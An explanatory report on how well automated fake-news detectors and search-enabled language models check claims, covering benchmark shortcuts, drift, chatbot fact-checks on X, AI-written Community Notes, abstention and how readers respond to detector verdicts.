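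Whether review is worthwhile depends on its cost relative to the harm of a missed fake. If reviewers always reach the right verdict, checking a typical flagged item, which has a 2.3 percent chance of being fake, is worthwhile only if the harm of missing a fake is more than about 43 times the cost of a check. For an unflagged item, which has a 0.43 percent chance, the threshold is about 232 times. Between these thresholds, only flagged items are worth checking. Above 232, every item is worth checking, but if there are too few reviewers to do that, the detector is still useful because they can start with the flagged items.

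Reviewers also make mistakes, and most of the flagged items they read will still be true. Suppose they have 90 percent recall and specificity, and their errors are unrelated to the detector's. They would correctly identify 6,300 fake items but also call 29,700 true items fake, so only 17.5 percent of their "fake" verdicts would be right. A quick human check is therefore not enough to justify removing a story. Reviewers need time to look for evidence. A second opinion on the items they think are fake would add relatively little work, since only 36,000 of the original million would need one.

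The 696,000 unflagged items still contain 3,000 fakes. If reviewers previously had no way to choose among the million items, these fakes do no more harm to the publisher or readers than they did before. The filter does harm if the platform starts to treat unflagged items as verified, or stops responding when users report them. *Forecasting the Growth of Social Media Information Cascades* (2026), which concerns tools for choosing what to review, recommends telling users that an item's absence from the queue is not evidence that it is true or harmless, and recording every case in which a reviewer overrules the tool. To estimate how many fakes the filter misses, reviewers would also have to check a random sample of unflagged items. Only about 0.43 percent of these are fake, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about four fakes, and a reliable estimate would take many thousands of checks.

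## Does a benchmark score hold for new events, sources and writers?

These error counts assume that a detector works as well on a live stream as it did in its test. Some test scores are far above 70 percent. *AI-powered tool developed by Keele scientists can detect fake news* (Keele University, 2025) reports a detector with 99 percent accuracy, and Inderscience's *Research pick* (2026) describes one with more than 98 percent on two datasets. On other benchmarks, similar programs score about 70 percent. One group of researchers got both high scores and scores near 70 percent from the same program, so much of the difference must come from the benchmarks.

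### Two near-perfect scores

*An Ensemble Modelling of Feature Engineering and Predictions for Enhanced Fake News Detection* (Asowo, Lal and Ani, 2024), the paper behind the Keele announcement, describes a system that combines the verdicts of several programs by vote. The system was 99 percent accurate on WELFake, a dataset of about 72,000 articles merged from four older collections. One of its programs, the language model BERT, reached 100 percent after the team adjusted its training settings.

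In its announcement, the university looks forward to a future model that identifies fake news with 100 percent accuracy. The team already had a model that scored 100 percent on WELFake, so the university presumably means accuracy on a harder task. A WELFake score can't show how far away that is.

Khan, Basheer and Tabrez Quasim (2026) also report 99 percent on WELFake in *A Transformer-Based Deep Learning Framework*. Gautam (2026), in *Indore IIM Researchers Develop AI Model To Detect Fake News With 79% Accuracy*, describes a detector from an Indian management school that scored 79 percent on the same dataset. The higher-scoring program fits WELFake better, but the ranking could easily be different on next month's news.

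Jonnala and Devi built the detector with more than 98 percent accuracy. Liu Xia (2026) reports in China's *Science and Technology Daily* that they are at the Koneru Lakshmaiah Education Foundation in India. The detector uses a transformer, a neural network that relates each word to the words around it. An algorithm modelled on how hunters track deer selects the detector's settings. Inderscience, which publishes the journal, does not name the two datasets in its summary.

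The summary describes the score as "missing just one or two fake news items in every 100", which confuses accuracy with recall, as the Michigan announcement did. Some or all of the errors could be real news items flagged as fake. Inderscience says the next step is a test on real social media content, so the score is not yet evidence that a platform could use the detector to screen posts.

### One program, five datasets

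*How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* (2023) trained and tested the same twelve programs on each of five datasets. The programs are no longer state of the art ("SOTA"). Six were transformers, and six were older methods that use the frequencies of individual words. All twelve processed only an article's title or a single statement. The table gives the results for CT-BERT, a version of BERT previously trained on 22.5 million tweets about the coronavirus.

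| Dataset | Source of the labels | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer | Accuracy of CT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOT | Publisher: Reuters is true, sites flagged as unreliable are fake | 52% | 99.9% |
| Kaggle "Fake News" | Articles marked reliable or unreliable | 51% | 96.4% |
| FakeNewsNet | Verdicts by GossipCop and PolitiFact | 75% | 85.0% |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Manual labels | 66% | 80.3% |
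| LIAR | PolitiFact's ratings of short statements | 56% | 69.7% |

Some of these scores are less impressive than they look. Calling every FakeNewsNet title true would give 75 percent accuracy, so CT-BERT's 85 percent closed only two-fifths of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. It closed a little under a third of the corresponding gap on LIAR and practically all of it on ISOT.

A program can label every ISOT title correctly by recognising Reuters headlines. Recognising the publisher doesn't help on LIAR, because all its statements come from PolitiFact, which rated each one separately. A score of 70 percent on LIAR may therefore be better evidence than 99.9 percent on ISOT that a program can tell true from false.

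LIAR has its own faults, which hold scores down. In *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to rate the truth of LIAR's statements. The model gave no usable rating for 69 of the 1,267 statements in the test set. One of the researchers read all 69 and judged that none could be evaluated without more information. Some were only headings, such as "On banning earmarks". The 2023 comparison of twelve programs, however, made LIAR easier by dropping statements rated "half true" or "barely true", more than a third of the total.

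*An Ensemble-Based Framework for Detecting Fake News and Mitigating Digital Misinformation* (2026) reports 90 percent accuracy on LIAR, so 70 percent is not a fixed limit. Researchers reduce the dataset's six ratings to two in different ways, which affects the difficulty, but a 20-point lead over so many other programs is still surprising. Testing this program on statements that PolitiFact rated after LIAR was compiled would help show whether it has learned anything that applies beyond the dataset.

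### How to score 99 percent without checking a fact

A developer who needs 10,000 labelled articles but can't afford to have anyone check them can quickly label them by source. The developer takes 5,000 articles from a news agency and labels them true, then takes 5,000 from sites listed as disreputable and labels them fake. The developer then shuffles the articles, trains a program on four-fifths of them and tests it on the rest.

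Every publisher in the test also supplied training articles, so a program that learns to recognise the publishers will score close to 100 percent. It will do so even if many articles on the disreputable sites are accurate, because those are labelled fake too.

A program can do badly on unfamiliar publishers and still score well if few of the test articles come from them. If 95 percent of the test articles come from familiar publishers, and the program is right on 99 percent of those but only 60 percent of the others, its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or 97 percent. Anyone who wants to use the program on new websites needs the 60 percent figure, which the overall score doesn't show.

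*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* tested programs on articles from publishers that were absent from the training set. Every program's accuracy fell by more than 10 percent, which is good evidence that familiar publishers had inflated the scores. The remaining accuracy may still depend partly on publishers, since a disreputable site that is new to the program may write much like the ones it has seen.

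Sometimes a single word identifies the publisher. Reuters reports normally open with a dateline such as "WASHINGTON (Reuters)", so a program given the full text of ISOT's articles can sort them by looking for the agency's name. Cleaning the text may not prevent this. Jonnala and Devi removed web addresses, punctuation and common words before training, which would delete the brackets around "Reuters" but leave the word.

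Deleting the word wouldn't be enough either. The programs in the 2023 comparison used only titles, which have no dateline, and four of the six transformers still scored 99.9 percent on ISOT. AdaBoost, one of the older methods, scored 85 percent with a vote of 50 simple rules, each based on one word. Its most accurate rule for ISOT used the word "video", presumably because the flagged sites often advertised videos in their headlines.

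Researchers who study automated social media accounts, or bots, have run into the same problem. *How Good Are SOTA Fake News Detectors?* cites Hays and colleagues (2023), who found that simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether an account had ever tweeted the word "earthquake", could separate bots from humans in some widely used datasets. Programs trained on one of these datasets were right only about half the time on most of the others.

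Topic can also predict the label. If a collection's fake stories are mostly about an American election and its true stories include plenty of foreign news, the name of a foreign capital becomes evidence of truth. AdaBoost's word lists included famous politicians and terms related to race. Naming one of those politicians would count toward a "fake" label even in a true story.

Shuffling also mixes dates, so earlier and later copies of the same story can be split between the training and test sets. Popular fabrications spread from site to site, and a dataset may contain several copies of one. If it contains two, and four-fifths of all articles go into training, there is an 80 percent chance that the other copy of a test article is in the training set. With five copies, the chance that at least one of the other four is there is 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8 percent. The program can then label the test article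 by matching it to a copy it was trained on.

A program can train on articles published after the stories it has to label. A report debunking the Pope's supposed endorsement of Donald Trump would help it label the original story fake, but no such report existed when the story appeared. A time-split test removes this advantage, because the developer trains the program only on articles from before a certain date and tests it on later ones.

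### Testing a detector on someone else's collection

Moving a detector to a different dataset removes most of these aids at once. The Michigan detector fell to about chance when it moved from crowd-written stories to celebrity gossip, and most of the transformers in the 2023 comparison did no better. Researchers in the 2023 study tested each trained program on the other four datasets. Even the two transformers that transferred best mostly had F1 scores close to 50 out of 100, which the researchers equate with random guessing. The main exceptions were programs trained on the Kaggle dataset.

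They concluded that older methods generalise better. AdaBoost classifiers trained on ISOT, LIAR or the Kaggle dataset had F1 scores of at least 74.8 on both FakeNewsNet and the COVID-19 dataset. But only 14 percent of FakeNewsNet's titles contain any of the words that the LIAR-trained classifier uses, so that classifier must give the other 86 percent the same default label, which was evidently "true".

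About a quarter of FakeNewsNet's titles are fake. Even if every title containing one of the classifier's words were fake, the classifier would detect at most 57 percent of the fakes, and its F1 score for fake titles could not exceed 73. The published scores therefore seem to be F1 scores for true titles. By that measure, a program that labeled every title true would score about 86 on FakeNewsNet and 80 on the COVID-19 dataset. AdaBoost's apparent success may come mostly from labeling titles true on datasets where most titles are true.

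The cause of the transformers' failures is also unclear. LIAR contains political statements and FakeNewsNet is mostly celebrity gossip, but the two also differ in date, format and standard of falsehood, and any of these differences could have lowered the scores. A news site that trains a detector on political articles and uses it on political articles would face a smaller change, so these scores probably underestimate how well its detector would do.

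Pelrine and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on LIAR and tested it on English items from CT-FAN-22, a dataset with three grades of truthfulness and an "other" category. RoBERTa classified 47.5 percent of them correctly. The best earlier system, trained on CT-FAN-22 itself, had scored 54.7 percent, and GPT-4 scored 67.8 percent without training on either dataset. RoBERTa could not answer "other", but excluding those items raised its accuracy only to 50 percent.

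For the second move, they built LIAR-New, a dataset of 1,957 statements that PolitiFact had checked between about October 2021 and November 2022. The original LIAR dates from 2017. Because the website, format and six-point scale stayed the same, this move comes much closer than the others to testing the effect of time alone. But the mix of verdicts changed. PolitiFact had rated 85 percent of the new statements "mostly false" or worse, so a program that called everything false would look very accurate.

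Three annotators sorted the statements in LIAR-New into 927 that a reader could evaluate as they stood, 581 that lacked important context and 449 that were impossible to evaluate. GPT-4 did worse as the statements became harder to evaluate, as one would expect of a program that draws on knowledge of the world, but RoBERTa did better.

RoBERTa did best on the statements that were impossible to check, so it can hardly have been checking them. Pelrine and colleagues suggest that it had learned patterns in PolitiFact's material that would not carry over to other sources. It may have learned, for instance, that vague accusations usually get a bad rating. A simpler possibility is that the labels on the impossible statements were more lopsided, so a program could score well by defaulting to the most common one. Either way, RoBERTa's score on these statements reflects what PolitiFact tends to publish.

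### News reports and ordinary users' posts

Many posts in social media datasets come from news organisations, whose writing differs from what ordinary users post. Belanger (2026), in *Rethinking Misinformation Detection*, a master's thesis at the University of Ottawa, argues that this makes detectors look better than they are on users' own posts. Belanger built a dataset that separates the two kinds of content, covering health, politics and war, and tested several language models on it. The models generally did better on the news content, though the gap varied with the subject and with how the models were trained or instructed.

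A benchmark score can mislead a platform that has a different mix of posts. Suppose a detector is right on 85 percent of news organisations' posts and 65 percent of users' posts. It scores 81 percent on a benchmark where 80 percent of posts come from news organisations, but 69 percent on a platform where 80 percent come from users, even though its accuracy on each kind of post is unchanged. If the developer reported accuracy on each kind of post separately, each platform could work out its own average.

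We can't tell from Belanger's comparison whether people would do better on the same posts. Users' jokes, fragments and personal anecdotes may confuse human readers too. A gap in accuracy between genres is a reason to doubt a detector's overall score, but only a human baseline for each genre could show whether the detector does worse than people.

### Why detectors go out of date

A detector that passes a time-split test can still become less accurate later because news keeps changing, a problem researchers call drift. For example, new words appear. The older methods in the 2023 comparison ignored any word that occurred in fewer than ten training items. LIAR was released before Covid-19 was known, so classifiers of this kind trained on it would ignore the word "Covid".

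The association between particular words and fake news can also change over time. A candidate's name may appear mostly in fabricated stories during a campaign and mostly in routine reports after the election. The truth of a claim can change too. "The president has resigned" can be false on Monday and true on Thursday, but a detector that uses only the text must give it the same verdict on both days.

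Aïmeur and colleagues warn that detectors can become ineffective within a few months. They don't report how much performance drops, and how quickly it drops presumably depends on the subject. False claims about vaccines recur for years, while rumours about a particular battle may be useless as training data a week later.

More recent training material should help, but its benefit can be overestimated. CT-BERT, which was trained on millions of tweets about the coronavirus, beat ordinary BERT by 5.3 points on the COVID-19 dataset. It also beat BERT by 6.7 points on LIAR, which predates the pandemic. CT-BERT is a larger model, and its size may explain most of its lead on both datasets.

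Drift would happen even if nobody tried to deceive a detector, but some writers do try. If a platform keeps hiding posts written in a certain style, people who spread falsehoods have a reason to change their style, and the detector's most useful clues may be the first to disappear. An ordinary time-split test can miss this because the writers of its later articles never had to get past that detector.

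The 2023 comparison simulated a change of writer by using Grover, an early text generator, to write new titles for existing articles. This kept the subject but changed the style, so it separates the two more cleanly than a move between datasets does. The older methods generally handled the change better than the transformers, although no program was best on every test. The experiment is weak evidence about current language models, which imitate journalists far better than Grover could.

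### When the shortcuts are good enough

A publisher's record is a reasonable clue, because a site that has published hundreds of invented stories will probably publish more. If a browser extension mainly warns people about known sites, a benchmark with the same publishers in its training and test sets resembles that job fairly well, and a score of 98 or 99 percent may hold up.

A list of rated sites could do the same job with fewer resources, though, and a publisher could look up its rating and dispute it. A text classifier is most useful for publishers that nobody has rated yet, but a shuffled test gives the least information about those. Judging people by their records can also be unfair to those who improve. Aïmeur and colleagues point out that a program that links certain writing styles to past fakes may suppress legitimate writers, even after they have changed their behaviour.

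Adjusting the threshold can recover some lost accuracy without retraining. When Pelrine and colleagues had GPT-4 rate LIAR's statements from 0 to 100 and counted scores of 50 or more as true, accuracy was 64.9 percent. GPT-4's scores were too high by PolitiFact's standards. Raising the threshold to 71, which worked best on a separate set of labelled statements, increased accuracy to 68.2 percent. This corrects GPT-4's response bias but does not improve its ability to distinguish true statements from false ones.

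Retraining can help more. After retraining on about 2,500 labelled titles from the COVID-19 dataset, the six transformers scored between 75 and 80 percent on the rest, compared with 66 percent for calling every title true. A few thousand labels may therefore be enough to make a detector useful on a new subject, although some of the gain could again come from shortcuts, since the training and test titles came from the same collection.

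Labels are hard to get in time. That dataset covers December 2019 to July 2020, and someone had to judge its contents before anyone could train a program on them. In the first weeks of the pandemic, when a detector would have been most valuable, there was little to train it on. Programs that search the web for evidence depend less on old labels, but they too have little evidence to find when a story is new.

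A developer who plans to retrain a program every month can test the plan on past data first. The program trains on articles from January to June and labels July's, then trains again with July's included and labels August's, and so on. To keep the test realistic, each verdict should enter the training set only from the date a fact-checker published it. If fact-checkers take six weeks, the program has to label August's articles without most of July's verdicts.

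## How well do current language models check claims?

Language models that can search the web are much more accurate on some kinds of claim than on others.

### From a post to a verdict

The model first breaks a post into claims that it can check separately. Caulfield (2026), in *Manual fact-checking is over*, gives an example from an automated checker. A post on X showed John F. Kennedy indoors having his back brace fastened, and blamed the brace for his death. The post contains three claims: the picture is genuine, Kennedy wore a brace, and the brace killed him.

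The model then searches for evidence on each claim and weighs the sources. In the Kennedy case, Caulfield added by hand a test for SynthID, a hidden watermark that some AI tools put in their images, and it showed that someone had made or edited the picture with AI. An auction catalogue contained a different photograph of Kennedy in a brace, and a published review of the medical records described the brace's role in the death as disputed. The three claims therefore get three different verdicts, which a single label of "fake" would hide.

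Finally, the model outputs a verdict or abstains. Gavi describes a Nigerian fact-checking bot, Dubawa, that alerts users when it has too little evidence, so that journalists can investigate. Dorsaf Sallami, a researcher in Montreal, is training a model to request more information when a claim is ambiguous, such as "Mark Carney is prime minister", which is true only in Canada.

Unlike the Michigan detector, a model with search can look up the price of a Nintendo Switch and change its verdict when the price changes. But it can also find the wrong page, rely on a bad source, or answer before reading anything.

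### Models without search

A language model without a search tool has to rely on what it learned in training. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o this way. In a competition at Penn State University, 110 people used language models to write 252 fake stories. Another 84 people each judged nine of the fake stories and nine real articles without using the internet, and GPT-4o judged the same material.

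Both the people and GPT-4o recognised about 60 percent of the fakes. GPT-4o did 68 percent better than the people on real articles, so the people recognised at most 60 percent of those. Wang and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's advantage to the amount of real news in its training data. That would help it recognise a true story but not a newly invented one.

Hoes, Altay and Bermeo (2023) found that GPT-3 was also nearly 70 percent accurate on PolitiFact claims when they reduced the ratings to true and false. Models without search do far worse on PolitiFact's full six-point scale. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on about 6,000 claims in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, and the standard models had macro-F1 scores between roughly 0.1 and 0.3. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, and random guessing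 among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

### What search adds

In *CommunityFact*, Singh, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) measured how much search helps models check claims from Community Notes, where X users write short corrections to misleading posts. They took notes from 2025 that raters had found helpful and used GPT-5.5 to turn each post and its note into standalone claims. They labeled a claim false if the note refuted it and true if the note supported it. The test set contained the 3,578 most recent claims, in five languages, about politics or finance. The table gives macro-F1 scores out of 100.

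| Model | Direct answer | With step-by-step reasoning | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 38.1 | 54.8 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.0 | 67.0 | 78.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 53.9 | 71.6 | 83.8 |

Without search, GPT-5-nano did little or no better than a program that called every claim true, which would score about 39. With search, it scored 76, even though it is one of OpenAI's smallest models. Scores also varied by subject and language. With search, Grok 4.3 ranged from 77 on French financial claims to 92 on Japanese ones.

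The team independently checked a sample of the claims and agreed with 90.3 percent of the labels. If we treat macro-F1 as accuracy and assume Grok's errors are unrelated to those in the labels, a score of 83.8 corresponds to a true accuracy of about 92 percent. That estimate would be too high if Grok's search found the notes themselves, because Grok would then have repeated their mistakes. The models also searched months after the notes appeared, when other people had had time to write about the claims.

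DeVerna and colleagues show how much an existing fact-check can help. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's macro-F1 score on the six-point scale, but 46 percent of its answers linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. In those cases the model had found the answer key. (Google's models gained nothing from search and almost never cited a source.)

The researchers also gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built, and the best score rose to 0.90. Each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the first three results 96 percent of the time. A score of 0.90 therefore shows that a model can find a verdict and copy it. That is useful for recurring rumours, but the score is weak evidence of how well a model checks new claims. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a Japanese benchmark that sensibly excludes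 two fact-checking sites from the evidence the models receive.

Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, tested something closer to working out an answer. They collected 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as a footballer's club or the contents of a drug label. The answers were in ordinary web pages, company filings and drug labels. Search raised the models' accuracy at checking claims about these facts by 27 to 42 percentage points. When the models answered open questions, they were right 86 to 95 percent of the time.

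The models often made mistakes because they did not open the pages they had found. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, answered from the short extracts in the search results more than half the time when it used its own search tool. In August 2026 it confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal, citing an old article on the company's site, although Enrique Lores had taken over in March. In tests where seven model configurations received the same search results, 6.4 percent of answers based only on extracts were out of date, compared with 1.3 percent when a model opened and cited a page.

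Harder questions might explain part of that difference, but another experiment makes this less likely. Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 of 50 outdated sports claims when it had to find the right page itself, and none when the researchers supplied that page. A smaller model, qwen3-8b, still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page supplied, so weaker models have trouble with reading as well as searching.

### Grok and Perplexity on X

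X users can ask for a fact-check under any post by tagging Grok, the platform's own chatbot, or a bot run by the AI search company Perplexity. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, found that users made 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, 7.6 percent of all their interactions with the two bots. Most concerned politics, economics and current events. In a smaller multilingual sample, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, classed 17.8 percent of requests to Grok as verification and found that its replies usually reached few people.

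To measure accuracy, Renault and colleagues had human fact-checkers rate 100 of the posts. Grok's ratings matched theirs 54.5 percent of the time, and Perplexity's 57.7 percent. The fact-checkers matched one another 64.0 percent of the time, significantly more often than either bot matched them. That 64.0 percent is the better benchmark for the bots, whose scores are not comparable with 70 percent accuracy on a true-or-false test because the ratings included at least one intermediate grade.

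A hundred posts is a small sample. If each post gave one independent comparison, the margin of error on Grok's figure would be about 10 points either way, and the 9.5-point gap between Grok and the fact-checkers could be chance. The published percentages aren't whole numbers, so there were presumably several comparisons per post, which makes the gap less likely to be chance. But more comparisons on the same posts can't show how the bots would have done on a different hundred.

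Versions of Grok that the researchers reached through its API, the interface for software developers, agreed with fact-checkers more often, at rates not significantly different from the 64 percent. This is weak evidence that they equalled fact-checkers, because with so few posts the study could easily have missed a real shortfall of several points. It is better evidence that results for a chatbot on a platform may not apply to other versions of the same model. Timing may also have helped, since a model queried after a post has circulated has more coverage to find.

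The two bots gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts they both rated. On 13.6 percent, one bot rated the post true and the other rated it false. At least one bot must have been wrong in each of those cases, so their average rate of outright error across all the posts they both rated was at least 6.8 percent.

In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, reading the bots' fact-checks made participants' beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other research. Participants' responses depended on their party when they knew that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

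### AI writers in Community Notes

Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write Community Notes. Each note begins as a draft that only some users can see. X shows it to everyone only if enough human raters find it helpful, including raters who have usually disagreed with each other.

*X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025), from the *Columbia Journalism Review*, looked at eight of these programs soon after they started. The programs wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes the public saw each day. When raters reached a verdict, they found the programs' notes helpful about as often as human notes, but well over three-quarters of all notes had no verdict.

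The reporters found several bad errors about current events. One program wrote a note describing a September 2025 incident as happening after Trump's presidency ended in January 2021. Another wrote that a video of the October 2025 "No Kings" protest in Boston was from 2017. Raters approved neither note, but a screenshot of the second spread, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated its claim in a post that has since disappeared.

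AI programs' share of notes has grown quickly. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, found that they wrote about 11 percent of helpful notes in December 2025 and 18 percent in early January. The paper *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) cites a later Indicator headline that eight bots wrote 50 percent of notes.

The best evidence about the quality of such notes comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026). Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. The AI writer searched the web and X, decided whether there was enough evidence for a note, drafted one and checked that its links worked. It published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave 108,169 ratings to the AI and human notes combined.

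X showed the public 13.07 percent of the AI notes and 18.02 percent of the human ones. Much of this gap may come from timing. X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so human notes usually came first and collected more ratings (a median of 51, compared with 22 for AI notes). X's formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero.

Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, counting "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters in the political centre gave human notes an average of about 0.79 and AI notes about 0.10 more. AI notes had a similar advantage among left-leaning raters but almost none among right-leaning ones. The researchers also recalculated the notes' scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. AI notes still scored higher, 0.21 to 0.18, but the difference in how many would have qualified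 for display was not statistically significant.

This is a strong result for the AI writer, but it concerns helpfulness, and nobody compared the notes with fact-checkers' verdicts. A rater may prefer a neutral, well-sourced note even if it is wrong. The AI writer also worked only on posts that users had already flagged, so the result doesn't show how well it would pick false posts out of an ordinary feed. Its advantage was large on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and small or absent on posts about AI-generated content.

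### Caulfield's overnight run

In November 2026, Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, set out to check pictures of that kind. Caulfield tuned a fact-checking program on a couple of hundred examples, then left it to run overnight on 82 new photos from X.

One picture supposedly showed Justin Bieber and Selena Gomez as children buying the video game *San Andreas* in 2004. The program found a 2011 interview in which Gomez said she had known Bieber for about two years. It also identified Xbox copies of the game on the shelf behind them, but the Xbox edition did not go on sale in North America until June 2005. Someone had posted the picture only the day before Caulfield wrote about it, and the program appears to have assembled this argument from scratch. In many other cases, it found an old fact-check of the same photo or a similar one.

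Caulfield read all 82 results and called them "far beyond what even one person in a thousand could do". The examples are impressive, and no style classifier could have produced them. But Caulfield built the program, judged its work and chose which results to show, and did not report how many errors it made. Even if independent fact-checkers had found no mistakes in the 82 results, the true error rate could be as high as 3.6 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence. Caulfield says the results need human validation, and expects every fact-checker to be supervising a similar process by mid-2027.

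### Accuracy and unanswered questions

A model that is allowed to decline questions can raise its accuracy by answering only the easy ones. NewsGuard regularly asks chatbots about false claims in the news. Of the 330 responses in its June 2025 audit, 198 refuted the claim, 94 contained false information and 38 gave no answer (NewsGuard, 2025). The chatbots refuted the claim in 60 percent of all responses, or 68 percent of those that gave an answer. A reader needs to know the share left unanswered to convert one figure to the other.

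The two measures can move in opposite directions. The table's figures for August 2024 and August 2025 come from beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, and the refutation figures were calculated from them by subtraction.

| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted it | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated it | 18% | 35% |
| Gave no answer | 31% | 0% |
| **Refuted it, as a share of answers** | 74% | 65% |

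By 2025 the chatbots refuted more false claims than before, but they also repeated nearly twice as many. If their other answers stayed the same, answering the questions they used to decline added 14 percentage points to the refutation rate and 17 to the rate of repeating falsehoods, so they got slightly more than half of those questions wrong. Whether that was progress depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

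Researchers treat missing answers in different ways. Walters and colleagues left them out of their accuracy figures, while NewsGuard counts them as failures. In *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West*, Lin and Blachez (2026) found in August 2026 that seven Chinese chatbots failed on 53 percent of pro-China false claims and ten Western ones on 24 percent. Most of that gap comes from counting missing answers as failures, because the Chinese chatbots often declined to respond. Users who got no answer were no better informed, but they weren't misled.

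To abstain on the right claims, a model needs some measure of its uncertainty. Its confidence is well calibrated if it matches its accuracy, so that the model is right on about 90 percent of the claims to which it gives 90 percent confidence. Suppose such a model checks 100 claims, giving 90 percent confidence to 60 of them and 60 percent to the other 40. It should get 54 + 24 = 78 right. If it answers only the first 60 and leaves the other 40 to a person, its accuracy should rise to 90 percent.

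Calibration alone is not enough. A model that gave every claim 78 percent confidence would be perfectly calibrated if it got 78 percent of them right, but its scores could not be used to decide which claims to pass on. Likewise, if a model gives 95 percent confidence to every answer, right or wrong, its scores don't distinguish its mistakes from its correct answers.

*LiveFact* (2026) tests models with evidence from three points in time: three days before a headline's date, the date itself and three days after. In one version of the test, the correct answer is to abstain if the evidence available by then is insufficient. A model that calls a rumour false at the earliest point and turns out to be right may only have guessed.

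### Above and below 70 percent

The 70 percent figure is out of date as a description of what the technology can do, because models with search now do better on short factual claims that are a few months old. The three such models in the *CommunityFact* test scored 76 to 84 percent, and models larger than GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.6 Luna would probably score higher. Lay readers did not judge the same claims, so these scores don't measure the models' lead over people.

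Recent propaganda is harder to check. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard asked six leading chatbots two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. They phrased one question neutrally and the other as if the story were true, for example asking why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots refuted the falsehood about three-quarters of the time. Google complained that NPR had counted some useful answers as failures.

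Because all 15 stories were false, the three-quarters figure measures recall and leaves out how often the chatbots would wrongly challenge true stories. NewsGuard had also written a fact-check of each story. Even so, the chatbots challenged the falsehoods more often than the first page of ordinary search results did, which is the alternative most people have.

Language models still have trouble checking claims about breaking news. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) reported on Grok's difficulties in June 2025, when AI-generated depictions of strikes and recycled war footage flooded X. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, users again asked Grok which pictures were real. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* found that mentions of Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, in Grok's replies rose from 3 on the day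 before the attack to 147 on its first day and 214 on the next.

Many of those replies concerned a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab. Some users claimed that the footage came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Grok did well here because Factnameh's staff had traced key footage to the school within hours, and it repeated their findings. ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned Factnameh, so its figures don't measure how often Grok was wrong. ASL19 does note that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material.

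Language models can give wrong answers about a claim even after a fact-check of it has been published. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims and fake content circulating online, and got misinformation from them both before and after it published its own articles on the subject.

Models also struggle when the right answer depends on the date or the place. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive subjects such as asylum support. But some chatbots gave old policies or figures as current, and several presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. When a chatbot's answers vary from day to day, its score on a test that asks each question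 once depends on the day of the test.

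## What happens when readers and platforms act on the verdicts?

A wrong verdict does harm only if someone acts on it. Suppose a local newspaper correctly reports that the town's water is contaminated, and a detector labels the story fake. If the verdict only sends the story to human review, a reviewer spends a few minutes clearing it and readers notice nothing. If the platform attaches a warning, some readers will dismiss a true report. If it ranks the story lower, fewer people will see it, and the newspaper and its readers may not find out why. If it removes the story, nobody can read it there.

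### Readers who see a detector's verdict

Tafur and Sarkar tested how readers use verdicts that are right 70 percent of the time. Each of their 40 participants judged 20 news items without help and 20 with a simulated detector's verdict of fake or real. Half the items in each set were fake. The researchers made the detector mislabel three of the ten fake items and three of the ten real ones.

The verdicts raised participants' accuracy from 60.5 to 68 percent, but the effect depended on whether the detector was right.

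| | Fake items judged correctly | True items judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 63.0% | 58.0% |
| Correct verdict | 85.7% | 72.1% |
| Wrong verdict | 50.8% | 34.2% |

A false alarm lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points and a miss by about 12. Participants agreed with 79 percent of the correct verdicts and 58 percent of the wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell when the detector was mistaken. That wasn't enough to improve on the detector's 70 percent accuracy, which four participants matched by copying every verdict.

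These results give a rough idea of what each response does to a story that would otherwise have 10,000 readers. The table assumes that a lower ranking halves the audience.

| What the platform does | Readers who believe a true story, wrongly flagged | Readers who believe a fake story, correctly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it up and queues it for review | 5,800 | 3,700 |
| Labels it fake | 3,420 | 1,430 |
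| Lowers its ranking | 2,900 | 1,850 |
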